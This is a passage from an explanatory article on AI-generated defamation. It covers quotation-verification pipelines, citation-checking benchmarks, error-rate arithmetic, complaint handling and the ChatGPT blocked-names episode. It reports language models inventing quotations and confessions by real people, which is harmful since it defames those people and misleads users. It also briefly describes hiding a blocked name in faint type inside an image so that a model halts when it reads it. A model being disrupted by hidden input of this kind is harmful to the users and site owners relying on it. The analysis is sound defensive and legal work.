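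3. It removes differences that don't matter, such as capital letters, line breaks and the style of quotation marks, and looks for the exact words.
4. If it finds no exact match, it looks for a close one.
5. It confirms that the source credits the words to the same person.
6. It decides what the user sees. If the words and speaker match, the service shows the quotation with a link to the passage. If the source supports the meaning but not the wording, the service paraphrases it without quotation marks and keeps the link. If nothing matches, the service withholds the statement and says that it could not find an interview.

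In the fourth step, the service should respond to a close match by copying the source's words, not by approving the model's. *Source-preserving alignment for robust evidence localization in scientific PDFS* (2026) describes a method for finding quoted evidence in research papers. It looks for an exact match and then, for quotations of at least five words, accepts the most similar passage if it scores at least 0.8 out of 1. This works well for locating a passage, but not for deciding what someone said. Suppose Ruiz had told the newspaper, "We knew the doses were wrong and said something." Eight of the nine words match the invented confession, so if the score were the share of matching words, the confession would pass at 0.89.

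Paraphrasing a quotation that has no source isn't safe either. "Ruiz has admitted that staff knew about the wrong doses" is just as false without quotation marks and nearly as damaging. Volokh said only that dropping the marks would "diminish" the harm, because readers take them as a sign that the words are real.

### What deployed systems do

A service can stop the model from writing quotations instead of checking the ones it writes. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* distinguishes extractive systems, which copy passages from a source, from abstractive ones, which compose new text. The software developer Simon Willison describes an extractive method that Matt Yeung named Deterministic Quoting. Ordinary code copies each quotation from the source document to the screen, so the model cannot alter it.

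Anthropic's *Citations*, a feature for companies that build products on its Claude models, works in much the same way. The software divides the supplied documents into sentences, the model indicates which sentences support a claim, and the software returns their text and location. Anthropic guarantees that each citation points to a real place in the documents, but not that every claim will have a citation. The feature can't cite scanned pages without extractable text. The guarantee covers only the copied passages, so a developer should still run the check on any quotation marks in the model's own prose.

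Volokh's original idea of searching the training data is also feasible. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) used a compact index of a large body of text to measure how much of a model's output appears there word for word. It splits the output into overlapping 25-character strings and calculates the share found in the index. The Ruiz sentence has 45 characters, so it yields 21 such strings. A low score would be a good reason to withhold the sentence, but a high score would be weaker evidence that it is genuine, because somebody may have written those words even if Ruiz never said them.

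When the sources are scattered, an AI agent can search them. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested AI systems on extracts from American legal briefs with planted errors, including quotations with one or two words changed. An agent based on GPT-5 found 84.4% of all the errors and 95.2% of the altered quotations, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its flags were correct. Half the extracts contained a planted error. Errors are rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of the flags would be wrong. The GPT-5 agent also took about 15 steps for each short extract, which would make it too slow and expensive to run on every answer. A developer could use an agent only for quotations that fail the simple search.

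### What the check misses

A program cannot look up some genuine quotations online. Ruiz might have spoken on local radio or to a newspaper with a paywall. In Liu and colleagues' test, 132 genuine citations were missing from the free database that the agents searched. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, while GPT-5 flagged only 25% because it also searched elsewhere. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* adds a third verdict for this problem, classing 21.7% of 40,840 AI-generated references as real, 42.9% as fabricated and 35.4% as unverifiable. A quotation check also needs an "unverifiable" category, and its message to the user should say that the service could not find an interview, not that Ruiz never gave one. If Ruiz had given an interview on the radio, denying it would be a false statement about Ruiz.

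The check searches only for matching words, so it misses errors in paraphrases, which may be more common. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM on a reporting task based on 300 documents about TikTok, and found at least one unsupported statement in 30% of the answers. Few of these errors involved invented names or numbers. More often, the model described a source in terms that the document did not support, or presented one person's opinion as a general fact. The people concerned could sue over many such sentences. NotebookLM's rate was 13%, against about 40% for the other two, which suggests that product design makes a large difference.

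An exact search can also fail on translated quotations. Most English quotations from Volodymyr Zelensky are translations, and two honest translators will choose different words. The service can copy a published translation and credit it, or show its own translation beside the original and label it as machine-generated.

A genuine quotation can also come from a different person with the same name. Quinn Emanuel describes *Battle v. Microsoft*, in which Bing's summary used the word "however" to join the biographies of Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, and Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. The case went to arbitration in 2024. If the summary had quoted the terrorist's own words at his trial, a check that compared only the words and the name might have accepted the quotation. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) traces many damaging answers to this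 kind of confusion. The program should therefore check a second identifying detail, such as the person's job or town.

Finally, the source itself may be false. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, found an online article quoting him on replacing the actor Robbie Coltrane with an AI avatar. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024), Binns never said this, and the site was full of AI-generated text. A quotation check would find the words, confirm the speaker and attach a link, making the fabricated quotation look more reliable. A partial remedy is to accept a match only from the outlet that supposedly conducted the interview, or from one with editors responsible for what it publishes.

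### A million quotations a day

As a hypothetical example, suppose a service produces a million quotations a day and invents 2% of them. Its check catches 95% of the invented quotations and wrongly flags 3% of the real ones.

| | Real | Invented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations produced | 980,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Passed by the check | 950,600 | 1,000 | 951,600 |
| Flagged by the check | 29,400 | 19,000 | 48,400 |

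The check misses 1,000 invented quotations a day. About 1 in 950 of the quotations users read is now invented, down from 1 in 50. But about 61% of the flags (29,400 of 48,400) are on real quotations. Real quotations outnumber invented ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the invented ones do.

With a better model, a larger share of the check's flags are wrong. If the service invents only 0.2% of its quotations, the same check misses just 100 invented quotations a day, but 94% of its flags are wrong. An engineer who sees only the 94% figure might conclude that the check has stopped working and turn it off, although it still removes 1,900 invented quotations a day.

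How the service handles flagged quotations therefore matters as much as how many it flags. If it withheld them all, users would lose 29,400 accurate quotations a day. The developer could instead run a slower search on the flagged quotations. If that search cleared two-thirds of the accurate ones and mistakenly passed 5% of the fabricated ones, users would lose only 9,800 accurate quotations a day, but they would see 1,950 fabricated ones instead of 1,000. A careful developer could defend either choice to a jury, provided it had worked out the figures beforehand.

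People cannot review all 48,400 flags, which at a minute each would take about 100 reviewers a full eight-hour day. If a program first selected the 1 in 50 that would seriously damage someone, two reviewers would be enough.

The check must still earn its cost under the Hand formula, which depends mainly on how many of the inventions would do real harm.

### After a complaint

In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh describes a way to handle complaints. In his example, a program invents a federal prosecution of a man he calls R.R., along with quotations attributed to real publications. Once R.R. reports this, someone at the company can search the publications and confirm that the quotations don't appear in them. The company then adds the false claim to a table, and a filter checks each answer against the table before the user sees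 it. In Volokh's view, a company that has received notice must take reasonable steps of this kind to avoid liability for knowing falsehood, and taking them should be enough.

A working process has five stages: record, reproduce, block, retest and reply.

The complaint form should collect the question, the complete answer, the date and any links, and the developer should save the matching entry from its own logs. After ChatGPT falsely called Arve Hjalmar Holmen a child murderer, reporters at The Decoder tried to reproduce the claim. *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* describes their failed attempts with ChatGPT and four other chatbots. Without the full chat history, the reporters could not rule out that his earlier messages had influenced the answer, which a developer with logs can check in minutes.

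To reproduce the error, staff should put the question to the service many times in fresh conversations, because the wording and content change from one answer to the next. If the false confession appears in a share p of answers, the chance of missing it in n attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fabricated quotation appears in 1 answer in 20, ten attempts to reproduce it will miss it about 60% of the time, and it takes 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. One failed attempt is therefore weak grounds for closing a complaint. Staff should also check whether the quotation is real while they try to reproduce it, which usually takes one archive search or one message to an editor.

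The block should stop the false confession in any wording, but not every answer that mentions Ruiz and the hospital. If the local paper later reports that an AI service invented a confession by a pharmacist, users should be able to find that story. Volokh expects such a filter to block some innocent text and miss some reworded falsehoods, and thinks the law should require only reasonable steps. He writes that a company claiming it cannot take even these steps should have to prove it, given what else its models can do.

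The developer then repeats its questions to check that the block works, and includes them in the tests it runs before each update. James Keene alleges that Google's AI repeated an accusation more than a year after he reported it, which shows why one round of testing is not enough.

The reply should tell Ruiz what staff found, what they changed and when, and how to report a recurrence. It should go out quickly, since an Australian intermediary has seven days to act and a German claimant may seek an order within a month. A high volume of requests need not prevent this. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* lists 76,626 requests to correct personal data, with an average response time of under 72 hours. Those requests cover all kinds of personal data, and correcting an account detail is much easier than investigating an interview, but the figures show that a large company can run a correction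 desk.

Developers should not grant every request. When an answer accurately reports what a credible source says and the subject disputes the source, Volokh is inclined to think the AI company should not have to investigate who is right. If Mayor Ruiz gave the interview and now regrets it, the developer should send the mayor a link to the article and leave the quotation in place.

### Blocking a name

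Developers can more quickly block the person's name. In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the chatbot broke off with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. A fixed rule in the software around the model cut off any answer that contained one of the names, while the model itself was unchanged. Ars Technica had first seen the error in mid-2023 with the name of Hood, the Australian mayor who had threatened to sue.

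The reasons for blocking the other names are less certain. Turley, an American law professor, had complained publicly that ChatGPT accused him of sexual harassment and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. Scorza, an Italian data-protection expert, had written about using EU privacy law to delete the data ChatGPT held about him. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, had made no complaint. Mark Walters, who was suing OpenAI at the time, was not on the list. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer by mistake, and it removed that block.

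The filter did stop ChatGPT from repeating the accusations, but at a high price:

- Everyone who shared a blocked name lost the use of it. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer who wants help sorting a class list.
- Other people could exploit it. The engineer Riley Goodside hid the name in faint type inside a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. A website could have kept ChatGPT from reading its pages in the same way.
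- It didn't reach every product. Companies that used OpenAI's models through its developer interface could still generate text about the same people.
- It removed true information along with false. Residents of Hepburn Shire could not ask ChatGPT about their own mayor.

In *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (2024), Turley describes the effect on the person supposedly protected. He told 404 Media, for its article *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, that OpenAI had never contacted him. He asks whether people might need a right to be known as well as a right to be forgotten, and finds no established precedent for a right to be known in the United States. Disappearing from a chatbot might be a tolerable remedy for a pharmacist who seldom appears in the news, but it would be a poor one for anybody whose work depends on being found.

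Web search and individual requests have largely replaced blocked names. ChatGPT now searches the web when a user asks who someone is, and noyb, the privacy group behind Holmen's complaint, credits this with ending the murder story, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains that people covered by some privacy laws, including the GDPR, can ask the company to keep specific inaccurate information about them out of ChatGPT's answers, and that the company reviews each request. OpenAI's privacy policy for users elsewhere, which ConductAtlas quotes, also allows requests for correction or removal.

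These are clear improvements, but neither fully solves Ruiz's problem. The service that quoted Ruiz was already searching the web. Noyb and Holmen still worry that the false story remains in the model and could reappear in an answer written without a search.

### Does the law reward developers who don't look?

The actual malice standard seems to give developers a bad incentive. A company that measures its errors, logs every flag and assigns each complaint to a named employee creates the evidence that Mayor Ruiz needs, while a company that does none of this leaves the mayor's lawyer little to find.

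In the example of the million quotations, 39% of the flagged quotations are false, so an employee who lets one through could say that it was probably genuine. If a more accurate check raised that share to 70%, the same employee would be knowingly showing users a quotation that was probably false. A company that intends to ignore its flags therefore faces less legal risk with a less accurate check.

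Checking quotations creates evidence of reckless disregard only if the company ignores what it flags. Withholding or paraphrasing flagged quotations shows the opposite, and the mayor cannot sue over words that nobody saw. The company also can't build one service for mayors and another for pharmacists. Failing to check is itself the fault in the pharmacist's negligence claim, so any check that claim makes worthwhile also covers the mayor. A company that never checked is in a worse position under English law, where it has to prove a reasonable belief, and under Canadian law, where it has to prove diligence.

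American evidence law also gives developers some protection. Under the federal rules, and similar rules in most states, claimants cannot use a later improvement, such as a quotation check added after Ruiz's letter, to prove that the developer was careless or the earlier version was defective.

Choosing not to investigate a complaint is riskier still. Volokh compares the developer to a *New York Times* reporter who hears from the subject of a story that it is wrong and publishes it without investigating. Citing *Harte-Hanks*, he calls that textbook reckless disregard. He also notes that bookshops and newsstands are liable for a libel they did not write once they know what it says, and sees no reason to treat a company more leniently when its own program composed the words.

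The objection still partly holds. In New York, the actual malice rule protects most statements on public matters, so a developer faces little pressure to look for fabricated quotations before a complaint arrives, whoever the victim is. Developers also face little pressure to run internal tests that nobody has asked for. Legislators could change this by barring claimants from using a company's voluntary error tests against it, as they do with some hospital safety reviews. But that would also deprive Ruiz of the best evidence that the company knew about the problem and did nothing.

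### Do strict duties suppress true speech?

The opposite complaint is that heavy duties will make developers remove too much. Volokh concedes in *The Volokh Conspiracy* that the threat of liability can deter reasonable designs as well as unreasonable ones. Jurors may sympathize with an injured person over a large corporation and find even the best available design unreasonable because it let one false statement through. In *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh says that perhaps the strongest argument for immunity is that an AI answer gives the user a useful starting point for more careful research.

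The U.S. Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Smith v. California* (1959), a case about a bookseller who stocked an obscene novel. The Court reasoned that if sellers were liable for books they had not read, they would stock only what they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books as well. An AI developer that had to pay for every false quotation might likewise stop its model from quoting anyone who could sue.

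The quotation check does much less damage than this suggests, because it removes quotation marks without blocking any subject. Many of the 29,400 real quotations it wrongly flags each day have a source that supports their meaning, and for those the user still gets a paraphrase and a link. The service can still report the full substance of any published criticism of the mayor. Users lose only the quotations that the service could not trace, and a reader who wants to criticise the mayor is better off without a quotation that may be invented.

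Complaints threaten true speech more than checks do, because a politician has an obvious motive to deny an embarrassing quotation and a developer saves money by agreeing. The blocked names are evidence of this, since OpenAI cut a serving mayor out of its chatbot even though no court had ordered it to block anyone. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* says hard-coded blocks are perhaps the cheapest way to avoid nuisance threats, but neither sustainable nor sensible. American libel law does not discourage such blocks, because saying too little about someone is not defamation. Companies lose users if their products refuse ordinary questions, and that pressure may have helped end the David Mayer block within days, but it is much weaker for the name of a small-town mayor.

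Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, would put the liability on users who publish an AI program's output without checking it. That is fair to a reporter who prints the Ruiz quotation, but it leaves Ruiz with no remedy if the hospital's chief executive reads the quotation and suspends Ruiz without publishing anything.

The concern about suppression is strongest under the English rule, because when a claimant sues over one of the 1,000 fabrications that a developer's check missed, the 19,000 that it stopped are no defence. The serious-harm threshold should dispose of most of those claims. If it didn't, a developer might stop quoting private individuals in England to avoid the risk, and users there would lose the genuine interviews too.
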